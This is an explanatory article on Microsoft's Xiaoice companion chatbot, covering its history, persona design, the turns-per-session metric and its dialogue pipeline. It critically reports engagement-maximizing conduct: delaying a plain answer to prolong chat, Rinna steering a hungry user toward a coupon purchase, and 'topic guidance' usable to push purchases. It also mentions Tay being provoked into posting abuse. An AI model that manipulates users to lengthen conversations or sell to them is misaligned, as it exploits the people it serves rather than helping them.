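# Xiaoice: how Microsoft's companion chatbot worked, and what is known of its effects on users

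## What Xiaoice is and where it came from

Xiaoice is a Chinese chatbot that Microsoft launched in May 2014 as a companion, a program people could talk to for company, with no particular task in mind. It ran inside messaging apps and wrote in the character of a teenage girl. It was developed by a team at Microsoft's software centre in Asia, which Microsoft turned into a separate company, Xiaoice, in 2020.

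*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018), Microsoft's main technical paper on the system, put Xiaoice's following at more than 660 million, counting everyone who had subscribed to it. *Much more than a chatbot* (Spencer, 2018), a feature on Microsoft's own news site, described love letters and gifts from fans, and a group who invited the chatbot to dinner and ordered an extra meal in case it came.

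The name 小冰 (Xiǎobīng) means "Little Ice" and is probably also a pun on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Language Log's *AI for youth* treats it as obvious that the second syllable refers to Bing, and the chatbot did come out of the search business. Its project leader, Li Di, was by his own account in charge of Bing when the project began in late 2013.

Chatbots were almost fifty years old by then. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, matched what a user typed against patterns he had written by hand and returned the user's words as a question. Parry (1971) and the later Alice also relied mainly on hand-written rules. Zhou and colleagues write that such programs did well only in constrained settings. A user who typed something the rules didn't cover got a vague or irrelevant reply.

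The other comparison is with the voice assistants of the early 2010s, such as Apple's Siri and Microsoft's own Cortana. People use an assistant to set an alarm or answer a question, and they want the exchange to be short. Xiaoice could do such tasks too, but as a companion its main product was conversation, and its makers wanted people to come back and keep talking. KrASIA's *Tracing an independent future for Xiaoice, China's most popular chatbot* describes this as a choice to go against the industry trend. Li says much the same in 凤凰网's *独家对话“小冰之父”* (2026), an interview with a Chinese news site whose title calls him the "father of Xiaoice". He recalls that everyone else was building voice assistants, while his team gave its project the code name "Social Agent". He was promoting a new company that makes AI agents when he said this, so he may be overstating his foresight a little.

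### Launch, generations and sister bots

Microsoft released Xiaoice on WeChat, China's main messaging app, on 29 May 2014, according to the fan-written encyclopedia 萌娘百科. Users could add it to their group chats, and by Microsoft's count they added it to 1.5 million within 72 hours. WeChat's owner, Tencent, removed it within days. About a month later it returned on Weibo, a public network similar to Twitter. It had more than 400,000 followers there when Global Voices reported on it in *Meet Xiaobing, the (Fun? Annoying? Creepy?) Chatbot Taking Over China's Weibo* (2014).

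Chinese newspapers quickly found that it made good copy. In late July 2014 Liu Jun of *Southern Weekly* interviewed it over Weibo, an exchange that Nautilus' *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot* (2016) reprints. Asked why it did not get angry at people who insulted it, the chatbot replied that Liu should ask its father. The reply is evasive, a bit cheeky, and would have suited a good many other questions equally well. (The character's age is slightly unstable in these early accounts. Global Voices has a girl of 16, Nautilus one of 17, and Zhou and colleagues one of 18, where it stayed.)

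Microsoft numbered Xiaoice's major versions as "generations". It released the first two in 2014, then about one a year up to the sixth, on 26 July 2018. The sixth is the last in the period covered by Microsoft's main paper, but the Xiaoice company presented a ninth in September 2021. Over these years Microsoft kept adding "skills", its word for modules that each handle one kind of exchange. Zhou and colleagues count more than 230, from recommending restaurants to telling stories and comforting someone who is upset. Microsoft also added speech, including a "full-duplex" mode in which the user and the chatbot could talk at the same time, as on a telephone, whereas the text version had to wait for each message.

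Of the features added to Xiaoice, poetry got the most notice. In May 2017 Microsoft published *Sunlight Without Glass Windows*, a book of verse that the system had produced after training on the work of 519 Chinese poets. *China's Robot Poet* (2017), in The World of Chinese, reports that the book soon reached first place among bestsellers on Amazon's Chinese site. It also notes that the book came out a week before a widely publicised match of the board game Go that featured Google's program AlphaGo. The sales are evidence of curiosity about a machine poet, but not much evidence of the quality of the poems or of whether anyone found the chatbot good company.

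Microsoft gave the chatbot different names and characters abroad. It was called Rinna in Japan, where it ran on the messaging app LINE, and Ruuh in India. The United States version, Zo, followed Tay, an experiment that Microsoft had withdrawn within a day in March 2016 after users got it to post abuse. Zhou and colleagues list five countries (these three, China and Indonesia) and more than 40 platforms. *Microsoft Spins Out Chinese Chatbot Xiaoice to Independent Operations* (2020) reported that by July 2020 the chatbot was operating only in China, Japan and Indonesia. Rinna lasted the longest of the sister bots, and its brand passed to the spun-out company along with Xiaoice's.

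### The independent company and what is left of it

Microsoft announced the spin-off on 13 July 2020. It kept a stake in the new company and continued to license its technology to it. Harry Shum, formerly one of Microsoft's most senior AI executives, became chairman, and Li became chief executive. Li told KrASIA that Xiaoice had begun as a "China First" product and would now expand across Asia into "emerging markets with strong growth and large populations", because the business depended on large numbers of people. Outside investors put money into the company in November 2020, and investors in a July 2021 funding round reportedly valued it at more than a billion dollars.

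The company also began to let users have a partner of their own. Until then, everyone in a given country had talked to the same character. Chen (2021), in a report for the Hong Kong Free Press, described a 26-year-old human resources manager in Beijing who went by the name Melissa. After a bad break-up, she had started a relationship with a virtual boyfriend that ran on Xiaoice's system. It answered her at any hour, and she preferred it to paying for therapy. In 2023 the company began to sell conversation with copies of real people. TechNode's *Xiaoice announces first batch of operational AI clones* (2023) reported that social media influencers had made the first of these, that users could reach them through an app called X Eva, and that the company planned to add new ones every Thursday until it had 300.

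In anything written after 2020, "Xiaoice" may refer to the original girl character, the company, or the software underneath a user's custom-made boyfriend. Melissa's experience is evidence about the custom-boyfriend software, while Microsoft's measurements, which end in 2019 at the latest, concern the original character.

The decline was fast. X Eva announced that it would end all services on 30 November 2025, citing a change of business strategy, according to a Chinese news report reproduced in OECD's *AI Companion Apps Face Regulatory Crackdown and User Backlash* (2025). By 2026 most of the founding team had left. Li had left earlier, after a struggle for control. The text of the 凤凰网 interview dates his departure to 2024, but the outlet's summary dates it to 2023. The later date fits better, since both say he had spent eleven years on a project begun in late 2013. In Li's account, which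 is one side of a bitter dispute, Shum would not let him train large language models in China. The interview describes Shum as the company's real controller. Li also says that he had the Japanese team do the work with computing power borrowed from Microsoft, and that he lost his job while he was investigating corruption inside the firm.

Some of Li's account also fits poorly with what he said while he was still in charge. TMTPost's *Exclusive Interview With Xiaoice CEO Li Di* presents him as opposing the race for larger models and more computing power, and proposing "AI Beings", or interactive characters, as a better course. In 2026 he said that he had fought until 2023 to build large models, though he added that a delay of a year or two matters little in the long run. Both can be true, since he could have wanted a model of his own without wanting to compete on size, but little in the first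 interview suggests that he wanted to build one.

Li's new company, Nextie, had a team of seven when 凤凰网 visited. It opened a product called 小团子 (roughly "little dumpling") to test users on 17 September 2026. The product consists of several AI agents that confer with one another. It is not legally or technically a continuation of Xiaoice, though Li says that whatever he is working on is Xiaoice to him. He has also turned against companion chatbots, the category Xiaoice helped to create, and told the interviewer that using emotional intelligence only to build a virtual boyfriend for chat is thinking too small.

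It is unclear from Chinese and English reporting whether the original 2014 chatbot still operates. Xiaoice returned to WeChat in September 2021, and the 2025 closure notice concerned X Eva, a separate app, so it doesn't show that every version of Xiaoice shut down the same day. It is also unclear who now runs the company day to day.

### Six ideas from the technology

Xiaoice was designed before today's large language models and worked by combining many smaller parts.

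The system can *retrieve* a reply. It stores past messages with the replies people gave to them, looks for stored messages that resemble the new one, and reuses one of their replies. Global Voices reported that, at launch, Xiaoice drew on 15 million pieces of real conversation from the Chinese internet. A retrieved reply usually reads naturally because a person wrote it, but that person was answering someone else, so it may not fit. "You'll pass next time" works here, while "I told you to practise parking" assumes a history that this user does not share. Retrieval also finds nothing suitable when no stored conversation covers the subject.

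The system can instead *generate* a reply. A neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers that engineers set by training it on examples, writes a new sentence one word at a time. It picks each word from those likely to follow the user's message and the words already written. This method can handle any subject, but it is more likely to produce replies that are dull or make no sense.

A *classifier* sorts an input into one of several fixed categories. Given the message about the driving test, it might choose "sad" from a list of moods. Zhou and colleagues mention classifiers that estimated a speaker's age and gender from the voice, and another that judged whether the user was addressing the chatbot or someone else. When a classifier is wrong, the steps that follow work from the wrong category.

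A *ranking model* scores possible replies and puts them in order. Retrieval and generation together may produce dozens of candidates, and the system picks from those near the top. Even the top candidate may be poor, so a system of this kind also needs a minimum score and a fallback for when no candidate reaches it.

A *knowledge graph* stores facts as links between named things. Zhou and colleagues print a sample conversation that turns to Ashin, the lead singer of the band Mayday. In a graph, "Ashin" and "Mayday" would be two points, and "is lead singer of" would be the line joining them. A program can follow such lines from a topic the user has raised to a related one the user has not mentioned.

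The last of the six, an *A/B test*, is a way of testing changes. A company divides its users at random into two groups, gives one the old version and the other the new, and compares what they do. Because only chance decides who gets which version, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. A company can use an A/B test to find out, for example, whether a new ranking model makes conversations longer, but not whether the longer conversations do users any good unless it measures that too.

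### Who produced the evidence

Nearly everything public about how Xiaoice worked, and how much people used it, comes from Microsoft employees. Four of them wrote the main paper, and two of those four, Li and Shum, went on to run the company that sold the product. No outsider had the logs or the source code, which makes the paper indispensable but has also kept anyone from repeating its measurements. It reports human ratings of replies, experiments on live users, and statistics from usage logs. It also prints sample conversations, which its authors selected.

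Press coverage is less independent of Microsoft than its volume suggests. Microsoft published Spencer's feature and republished the Nautilus article on its site. The figure of 660 million users appears in Microsoft's 2018 paper and feature, Chen's 2021 report and 凤凰网's 2026 report, but it probably comes from a single count by the company. The reporters' interviews with users are original material, but these users are few and were included because their stories were striking.

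Research on emotional effects comes mostly from academics outside the company, who have surveyed and interviewed users of companion chatbots. The controlled trials tested later products from other makers, so applying their results to Xiaoice requires further argument. The record of Xiaoice's failures is more independent, because journalists, scholars of Chinese censorship and regulators could see what it posted in public, or that it had disappeared.

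## The design aim: IQ, EQ, a fixed character and longer conversations

Microsoft's staff explained the thinking behind Xiaoice in two papers, both co-written by Shum and Li. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) surveyed fifty years of chatbots, with Xiaoice as the case study. Zhou and colleagues wrote the fuller technical account and published a revised version in *Computational Linguistics* in 2020. In both papers, the goal is a companion with which people form a lasting emotional connection. To achieve this, the designers wanted Xiaoice to have two sets of abilities, which they called IQ and EQ, and a single consistent character. They judged success mainly by how long people kept talking.

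### IQ and EQ

"IQ" here covers knowledge, memory, understanding language and images, reasoning, prediction and writing text, all of which the chatbot needed to answer a question or recommend a film. "EQ" consists of empathy and social skill. Zhou and colleagues define empathy as understanding or feeling what another person is experiencing, but they require only that the system identify the user's emotions from the conversation, track how they change and work out what the user needs. A program can do much of this by labelling messages, and it can label a message "sad" without feeling sad. Neither paper claims that Xiaoice felt anything.

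Social skill means giving a reply that suits the person, such as a joke, some comfort or a change of subject. Zhou and colleagues print a Japanese conversation in which the system brings up a new topic at the third turn, when the talk has stalled, and mostly listens at the fourth and seventh turns, when the user has plenty to say. Shum and colleagues add that the user should feel well understood and be "inspired to continue to converse with the bot". Because EQ defined this way includes the user's wish to keep talking, long conversations are a poor independent check on how good the system's EQ is.

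Zhou and colleagues also mention a looser standard, the "time-sharing test", in which a person divides their time between human and machine companions. They write that the machine can be called "empathetic" if the person enjoys its company. By that standard, a program that told good jokes could count as empathetic even if it had no information about anyone's mood.

In Microsoft's papers, "emotional intelligence" is best read as a name for a group of engineering targets. Psychologists use the term for something a person has, usually an ability to perceive, understand and manage emotions, including one's own. Xiaoice had no emotions of its own to manage, so much of that meaning does not apply to it. The works that Shum and colleagues cite for EQ include two books by the science journalist Daniel Goleman, who popularized the idea in the 1990s, and a work entitled *A critique of emotional intelligence*.

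Li gave journalists a more practical reason for putting EQ first. In 张's *微软错失移动时代后 对情感AI与商业的另类反思* (2018), an interview for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, Li said that there would have been no need to explore EQ if the AI had been clever enough, but that it wasn't. A chatbot that can't answer a question can still sympathise, tease or change the subject. Li told Spencer that his team had deliberately thrown out data from factual questions and simple commands, and kept data that would help build a personality. Some early users disliked the result, but others stayed and began to treat the chatbot as a social being.

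The interview with 张 also contains the clearest account of how the team learned which remarks were emotionally suitable. Bing's logs had shown that people expressed feelings in their searches. Someone looking up the height of the basketball player Yao Ming, for example, might also type "so tall!" Search engineers had treated such phrases as noise, but the Xiaoice team used them as remarks for Xiaoice to make. When Yao Ming came up in a chat, Xiaoice would try "so tall!", and the system would learn to avoid the remark if people found it hard to respond to.

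Two exchanges in the paper by Shum and colleagues illustrate how IQ and EQ were supposed to work together. In the first, a user asks how big China is. The chatbot answers well, giving the area, 3.71 million square miles, and adding that this is about the size of the United States, a comparison meant to be familiar to the user. In the second, a user asks what time it is. Xiaoice has the answer but does not give it at first. It replies with something related and continues the conversation for a while, then gives the correct time and asks whether the user is planning a new trip.

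Shum and colleagues say that the delay may help the system understand what the user wants, and that it extends the conversation and takes it in a more interesting direction. But a delay can extend the conversation without helping the system understand the user. A bored user might enjoy the detour, while someone with a train to catch would find it frustrating. A direct answer takes one turn and the detour takes several, so the detour scores higher on a count of turns in both cases.

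### Choosing the character

The designers wanted a consistent character because they thought it would show people what to expect and, over time, earn their trust. According to Shum and colleagues, the character's settings include age, gender, speaking style, general attitude, level of knowledge and accent. Microsoft designed different characters for different regions and platforms. The WeChat character in China is an 18-year-old girl who is reliable, sympathetic, affectionate and funny, and knows a great deal without showing off.

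Zhou and colleagues report that they chose Xiaoice's persona by collecting the conversations of millions of users and labelling each user as having a "desired" persona or not. Users who swore, bullied or made inappropriate requests did not qualify. Most of the users who qualified were young and female, and the paper gives this as the reason for making Xiaoice an 18-year-old girl.

That "therefore" needs more evidence than Zhou and colleagues give. Suppose that young women made up seven in ten of the polite users and also seven in ten of all users. Then young women were no more likely than other users to be polite, and all Microsoft learned from the labelling was who its users were. To rule this out, one would need to know the share of young women among the rude users. The paper does not give that share, or the size of the majority among the polite users.

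Even if young women were more polite, people would not necessarily want a companion who resembles the most polite users. A retired man might prefer someone nearer his own age. Being polite is also different from being good company, and the label recorded only the absence of certain kinds of bad behaviour. Presenting the chatbot as a teenage girl might also affect how users behave towards it. In the same passage, Zhou and colleagues cite research on how conversational systems respond to sexual harassment as an example of the ethical questions to consider when designing a persona, but they don't explain how it affected their choice. Microsoft could have run an A/B test of different characters, but Zhou and colleagues don't report one.

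The analysis may also have played a smaller part than this account suggests. An earlier version of the paper by Zhou and colleagues presents the 18-year-old girl without mentioning "desired" users. Li told Spencer that the team first meant the character to be 16, and raised her age to 18 when her abilities grew and she began to take on "jobs". Fans then voted that she should stay 18 forever. Shum and colleagues give her age as 19. The analysis could have settled that the character would be a young woman and left her exact age to the team, which would reconcile most of these accounts.

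A technical lead on one of the Xiaoice teams described a less angelic girl than the one in the paper. The lead was interviewed for *Socialbots in the Context of Interaction* (Han, Zhang and Dou, 2025), which draws on interviews with thirty specialists between 2018 and 2024, six of them from the Xiaoice company. The lead said the team used "persona" to mean a few basic facts and a temperament, in this case a girl who lives in Beijing and is playful, outgoing and a bit of a troublemaker. The lead also described four other parts of the character: its understanding of the world and its place in it, its way of dealing with people (telling jokes, say, or talking back), its opinions, and its style of speech. A shy character, for example, might express annoyance only with a "hmph".

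Yongdong Wang, who ran the Microsoft group that made Xiaoice, had described something similar in a 2016 essay in Nautilus. Wang wrote that the chatbot could become impatient or lose its temper, and that this unpredictability was part of what made it seem human. That is hard to reconcile with a girl who is "always" sympathetic, though a real person can be both affectionate and rude.

Microsoft wanted Xiaoice to encourage long conversations and stay consistent, but it did not fully achieve the consistency. In a table comparing chatbots, Shum and colleagues give Xiaoice's main technical limitation as "inconsistent personality and responses in long dialogue".

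### Counting turns

A program that books flights either books the flight or fails, so its makers can count successes. A companion has no such task. The traditional test for chatbots was the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell the program from a person, but Shum and colleagues thought it the wrong measure of emotional engagement, since a person may enjoy talking to something they know is a machine. They proposed conversation-turns per session, or CPS:

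$$\text{CPS} = \frac{\text{total number of turns in all sessions}}{\text{number of sessions}}$$

A turn is one message from the user and the chatbot's reply, judging by how Zhou and colleagues number their sample conversations, so a session of 23 turns contains about 46 messages. Wang's essay and 张 confusingly call the measure "conversations per session", but they too count rounds of back and forth.

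Microsoft reported an average CPS of 23 for Xiaoice, but a few people who talk for hours can raise this kind of average a lot. For example, if three people each have one session, of 4, 10 and 55 turns, the average is 23, although none of them had a conversation close to that length. Without the 55-turn session, the average would be 7.

The average can also rise because people leave. If the person with the 4-turn session gives up on the chatbot, the remaining two sessions average 32.5 turns. The average also depends heavily on where one session stops and the next begins. Ten turns at lunch and ten more at bedtime could count as one session of 20 or two of 10, and neither paper's definition includes the length of silence that separates sessions.

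Shum and colleagues used CPS to sort conversational systems by purpose. A search engine should have a CPS of 1, because a person who has to search again has not found what they wanted. They expected 1 to 3 turns from a personal assistant, which may need to ask what the user means, 3 to 7 from a system that handles tasks such as travel planning, and 10 or more from a social chatbot. The same CPS can therefore indicate failure in one kind of product and success in another, and Xiaoice included both kinds.

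Later companies continued to use this measure. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), a paper on the Chai chatbot platform, defines "mean conversation length" with effectively the same formula. It also measures retention, the share of users still using the chatbot a given number of days after their first conversation. Retention is closer to what Xiaoice's designers meant by a lasting connection, but it is slower and more expensive to measure.

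### Conversation as a series of decisions

Zhou and colleagues also described the design mathematically as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of choices with uncertain results. At each step, a decision-maker observes the current *state*, takes an *action*, receives a *reward* and arrives in a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state, written $a = \pi(s)$. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

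In a chat, the state is a summary of the conversation so far and the action is a reply. The user's next message then supplies the reward and changes the state. Conversations come in stretches of several turns, so choosing each reply separately would be awkward. Zhou and colleagues borrowed the *option* from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), who studied how machines learn from rewards. An option is a course of action that may last several steps, and each of Xiaoice's skills is an option. An upper-level policy picks the skill, and that skill's lower-level policy picks the replies until the skill finishes or another takes over.

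The sample conversation about the singer Ashin shows both levels. It starts with General Chat, the skill for conversation without a set topic. At the fourth turn the upper level switches to a skill for talking about music, and the lower level then finds things to say about singers. At the fifteenth turn a third skill offers a song, and at the eighteenth a fourth deals with concert tickets, but the user experiences all this as one chat.

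Zhou and colleagues name CPS as the reward but do not write down how much each turn is worth. The simplest reading is one point per turn. If a session lasts $T$ turns and each reward $r_t$ is 1, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] = \mathbb{E}[T],$$

which means that the expected total reward is just the expected length of the session. On this reading the best policy is whichever one keeps people talking longest. The process also stops when the dialogue stops, so the policy earns nothing if the user comes back the next day. The authors wanted long-term engagement, but the long term is not in the model as they describe it.

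The upper level of Xiaoice's policy consisted of triggers, some learned from data and others simple keyword rules, and staff wrote the lower-level policies of most skills by hand. A computer therefore did not work out the best policy and run it. The team at Microsoft did much of the trial and error by releasing new features, watching how users responded and keeping what worked. The team described this as balancing exploitation (doing what already keeps users) against exploration (trying something new that might do better). Xiaoice also explored a little when it brought up Ashin at the fifth turn and learned something about the user's taste in music.

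*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* concludes that the formulation provided "useful design guidelines", but that the effectiveness of building the system within one unified framework "remains to be proved". Xiaoice had started as a retrieval system, and its developers added other parts over time. According to the paper, they could have tuned these parts together if they had been able to model the "intrinsic rewards that motivate human conversations". They did not have a good model of what people get out of talking, so they used the number of turns as a stand-in.

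### The case for longer conversations

The argument for that stand-in starts from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's 1943 list of basic human needs, which includes affection and belonging. According to both papers, a chatbot with enough EQ can help to meet these needs, but this usually takes a lot of conversation. People will keep talking to a companion that gives them what they need. Shum and colleagues conclude that Xiaoice's high CPS and very long sessions "demonstrate the value of XiaoIce to users in their daily lives".

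Nobody had to talk to Xiaoice, and people could stop at any moment, so it is reasonable to infer that the millions who carried on wanted to. Zhou and colleagues at one point describe CPS as an indication of people's willingness to share their time with the chatbot.

The further inference, that people who want to keep talking are having a need met, is much weaker. Even if people whose needs are met do talk for longer, people also talk for longer because they are curious, are trying to trip the chatbot up, have to repeat themselves when it misunderstands them, or are still waiting for it to answer a question. Zhou and colleagues write that happiness and meaningful conversation often go together, but a long conversation isn't necessarily meaningful.

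Other researchers were more cautious about using conversation length as a measure of quality. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022), a survey, notes that Amazon also treated length as a good sign in its competition for social chatbots, but considered it alongside coherence and variety of topics. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) describes a chatbot whose user ratings rose with the number of turns up to a point and then fell.

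Microsoft also had a commercial reason to want long conversations. People reveal more about what they want in a longer chat, which makes it easier to sell them something. Shum and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which a user tells Rinna, the Japanese version, that they are hungry. Rinna recommends a kind of biscuit, keeps talking until the user wants to try it, and then prompts the user to ask for a grocery store coupon. They report that Rinna turned more people into customers than the store's usual advertising channels did.

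Zhou and colleagues recognized that a chatbot could inflate its CPS with bland replies. They cite studies showing that a question such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can lengthen the conversation in progress, but argue that in the long run few people will go back to a chatbot that always talks like that. They therefore measured *expected* CPS, an average over millions of users and usually over one to six months, and also tracked the number of active users (NAU). A practical skill such as giving a quick weather report shortens the session, but it makes Xiaoice more useful and so, they believe, strengthens the bond with the user in the end.

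Averaging over six months guards against some tricks. If bland questions lengthen this week's sessions but annoy people into shorter ones for the next five months, the average will fall. It is less sensitive to people who leave altogether, because they have no more sessions to count. Their departure should show up in the number of active users, but Zhou and colleagues equate active users with subscribed users, and someone can lose interest in a chatbot without unsubscribing. A tactic that people do not much mind, or that works because it keeps them waiting, could raise the average for the whole six months. Zhou and colleagues claim only that their method removes "many possibilities" of gaming, which seems about right.

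Averaging session length over many months also does not show whether the same people kept returning. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) suggests that longer sessions can go with fewer return visits. Among users of Zo, Xiaoice's American counterpart, the tenth with the longest sessions had fewer sessions than average, and the tenth with the most sessions had shorter ones. These are correlations, and people who like one long talk may just be different from people who like to drop in. But if longer sessions do cause people to return less often, a chatbot designed to prolong each conversation could lose some of the lasting connection it was meant to build.

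## How Xiaoice read a message and decided how to respond

Before Xiaoice looked for a reply, it turned the user's message into a set of labels and chose which of its many parts should answer. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with the 19-turn conversation about the singer Ashin. The user is nervous because his company wants him to be lead singer in a singing competition. Xiaoice encourages him and, at the fourth turn, brings up its idol, Ashin, who also sings lead in a band. The user shows little interest and at the tenth turn says he is going to bed, but at the eleventh he writes "You like Ashin that much, huh?" (你这么喜欢阿信啊).

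A person would probably read this message as gentle teasing from someone who doesn't much care about Ashin but doesn't mind talking a bit longer. To interpret it, the system could use only the message's eight Chinese characters, the conversation so far and whatever it had stored about the user. The version of the system that Zhou and colleagues describe launched with the sixth generation of Xiaoice.

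### Working memory and rewriting

The system kept track of each session in a "working memory", which started empty. At every turn it added the user's message and its own reply, the labels it had given them, and the names of people and things they mentioned. By the eleventh turn of the sample conversation, working memory held ten exchanges and the name Ashin.

Xiaoice's working memory did not last between sessions, so anything it needed later had to be stored elsewhere. At the end of the conversation, for example, it offers to tell the user as soon as Ashin has a concert coming up, and when he accepts, it replies that it has made a note. The system also had a longer-lasting profile of each registered user. Shum and colleagues, describing social chatbots in general, write that such a profile holds the user's age, gender, background and interests, as well as an emotional status that the system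 updates often.

The system then rewrote the message so that it would make sense by itself, because later stages compared it with stored messages, and a bare "Okay" resembles a huge number of otherwise unrelated ones. An existing program picked out names of 13 types, and the system linked them to names already in working memory. The system then replaced pronouns with the names they stood for and completed sentence fragments.

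The message at turn 11 needs no rewriting, since it is a full sentence and names Ashin. At turn 12 the user writes that he neither likes nor dislikes "him", and the system changes "him" to "Ashin". At turn 14 he says he has never heard of "that", which the system replaces with *The Time Machine*, the song Xiaoice has just mentioned. Xiaoice offers to send it, and he answers "Okay", which the system rewrites as "Okay, send The Time Machine".

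The English translation makes this look easier than it was. In the Chinese conversation that Zhou and colleagues print beside the translation, the messages at turns 12 and 14 contain no pronouns. The user's words are closer to "neither a hater nor a fan" (不黑不粉吧) and "Oh? Haven't heard" (哦？没听过). Chinese speakers often leave out words the listener can infer, so the system had to detect that something was missing and work out what.

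A mistake at this stage would affect every later step. At turn 14, working memory contained both the singer and the song. If Xiaoice had filled the gap with "Ashin", it would have taken the message to mean that the user had never heard of the singer, whom they had been discussing since turn 5, and it might have started explaining who Ashin was.

### Labels for the user and for the reply

The system described the user in a "query empathy vector". A vector is normally a list of numbers, but Zhou and colleagues print this one as a list of named entries. Four classifiers supplied the entries that could change from turn to turn:

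- The topic classifier judged whether the user was continuing the same topic or starting a new one, using a list of topics compiled in advance.
- The intent classifier chose one of 11 kinds of conversational act, such as greeting, requesting or informing.
- The sentiment classifier chose one of five emotions and recorded how the user's emotion had changed during the conversation.
- The opinion classifier judged whether the user's reaction to the topic was positive, negative or neutral.

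Microsoft trained these classifiers, and the model that resolved pronouns, on 10,000 hand-labelled conversation sessions. If the system could identify the user, it added details from their stored profile.

It also produced a "response empathy vector", which described the reply it wanted. These are the entries for turn 11:

| Entry | User (query empathy vector) | Reply wanted (response empathy vector) |
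|---|---|---|
| Topic | music, Ashin | music, Ashin |
| Intent | request | inform |
| Sentiment | sad, nerves → neutral | happy |
| Opinion | neutral | positive |
| Age | 25 | 18 |
| Gender | male | female |
| Interests | singing, music | music, games, movies, singing |
| Occupation | salesman | AI chatbot |
| Personality | quiet, serious | reliable, sympathetic, affectionate |

(The paper has "quite, serious", presumably a slip for "quiet".)

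In this conversation, the user never mentions his age or that he is a salesman, so those entries must have come from his profile. The sentiment entry summarises how his mood has changed. "Nerves" comes from his opening message, and "sad" probably comes from turn 7, where he writes that he is 郁闷 (fed up or down).

The system assembled the response empathy vector from three sources, rather than using one trained model to write the whole vector. The topic manager, which decided when to change the subject, supplied the topic. The system worked out the intent, sentiment and opinion from the user's entries using "a set of heuristics", or rules of thumb. It copied the remaining entries from Xiaoice's fixed persona, so they would have been much the same whoever was talking.

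According to Zhou and colleagues, this vector indicates that Xiaoice "shares the feeling of the user", but the entries don't really support that. The two vectors share a topic, but the user's mood is neutral and he has no strong opinion of Ashin, whereas the reply is supposed to be happy and favourable to Ashin. An enthusiastic fan may well be better company than a second person with no opinion, but the user doesn't share that enthusiasm.

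Xiaoice replied, "Why not? You don't like him?" This is a question, although the response empathy vector specified a reply that informs, so the system's replies did not always match the vector. The neural response generator used both vectors to write new replies, and the candidate ranker compared each possible reply with the response empathy vector, among several other factors.

### The dialogue state

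The system combined the results into the dialogue state, its summary of the conversation at that turn:

$$\mathbf{s} = (Q_c,\ C,\ \mathbf{e}_Q,\ \mathbf{e}_R)$$

Here $Q$ is the "query", Microsoft's word for the user's message, and $Q_c$ is that message after rewriting. $C$ is the context, or the conversation up to that point. $\mathbf{e}_Q$ and $\mathbf{e}_R$ are the query and response empathy vectors. The system used all of $\mathbf{s}$ twice, first to choose a skill and then to find a reply within that skill.

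Including $\mathbf{e}_R$ in the state is slightly odd, because a state in a Markov decision process describes the situation in which the decision-maker has to choose, while $\mathbf{e}_R$ describes the reply about to be chosen. Before the policy ran, heuristics had determined that the reply to the question about Ashin should be cheerful and speak well of him, so some of the decision about how to respond was made outside what the theory calls the policy.

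### Choosing a skill

Xiaoice sent ordinary text and transcribed speech to Core Chat by default. Core Chat consisted of General Chat and several "Domain Chats" for subjects such as music, films and celebrities. Pictures and video clips went to a skill that commented on images.

The other skills had their own triggers. The command "XiaoIce, what is the weather today" started the weather skill. A photograph of food could start a skill that reported calories and protein. Phrases close in meaning to "counting sheep" started a bedtime skill, which Zhou and colleagues call an "intimate midnight companion" for thousands of users.

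Sometimes one message triggered several skills. A photograph of someone's dinner, for instance, suits both the image-commenting skill and the food skill. The system chose between them using each trigger's confidence score, a priority order that staff had set in advance, and the context of the session. It also tended to let the current skill finish, because frequent switching would make the conversation disjointed. This could be a problem if a user became upset halfway through a tongue-twister game. Whether Xiaoice stopped the game would depend on the comforting skill's priority, which Zhou and colleagues do not give.

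The choice was easy at turn 11 because the message was text, the subject was still Ashin, and the music chat that had begun at turn 4 could continue. Turn 15 was harder because the user's "Okay" meant that Xiaoice should play a song. A keyword rule would find nothing to act on in "Okay", but the rewritten message, "Okay, send The Time Machine", is a plain request, so the rewriting probably made it possible to switch from chatting to playing the song.

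### Changing the subject

Within Core Chat, the topic manager decided at every turn whether to move to a new topic. Zhou and colleagues write that it did so when Xiaoice knew too little about the current one, or when the user was getting bored. The decision came from a boosted tree, a model that adds up the results of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before. It looked for three signs:

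- Core Chat had failed to find a valid reply and had used an editorial response, one that staff had written in advance.
- Xiaoice's reply merely repeated what the user had written, or added nothing new.
- The user's messages were becoming bland, such as "OK", "I see" or "go on".

Only the last of these is about the user's behaviour. The other two are signs that Xiaoice itself was being dull, which is worth checking because the user may soon get bored. A bland reply from the user is ambiguous, though, since "go on" can come from someone who is bored or from someone who wants to hear the rest of the story.

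When the model triggered a change of topic, the system searched a database of popular topics and comments about them, which Microsoft had collected from internet forums, including Douban in China and Instagram in the United States, and updated from time to time. Another boosted tree ranked the results by five criteria. A good topic was related to the conversation but new to it, was still current, suited the interests in the user's profile, was popular online or among Xiaoice's users, and had often been taken up when Xiaoice suggested it before. Microsoft trained both models on 50,000 sessions whose topics people had labelled. In a live test, the topic manager made conversations slightly longer.

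Zhou and colleagues give the Ashin conversation as an example of how the topic manager worked. They say Xiaoice detected that the user did not know Ashin well and was about to leave, because he had written "Ah! Boring" and "Okay, I am going to bed", so it moved to a related topic, the song *The Time Machine*.

The conversation fits this account poorly. "Boring" is a translation of 郁闷, which describes the user's low mood, not a dull conversation. He wrote it at turn 7, and Xiaoice did not mention the song until turn 13. In between, he explained that he was only fishing for affection, received a virtual hug, told Xiaoice that its hugs always made him feel better, and said he was going to bed. He then revived the conversation himself by bringing up Ashin again, before the topic changed.

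At turn 7, Xiaoice replied "What is it?", which works whether the user is bored, unhappy or playing. A vague reply like this can be suitable even when the label is uncertain.

A chatbot can also change the subject gradually. Shum and colleagues describe "topic guidance", in which the system has a target topic and, at each turn, favours replies that are closer to it. They present this as a way to lead a conversation to a "positive, desired topic". The chatbot or its maker chooses the target, so the same method could lead someone away from brooding over a bad day or towards buying a product.

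### Comfort as a triggered skill

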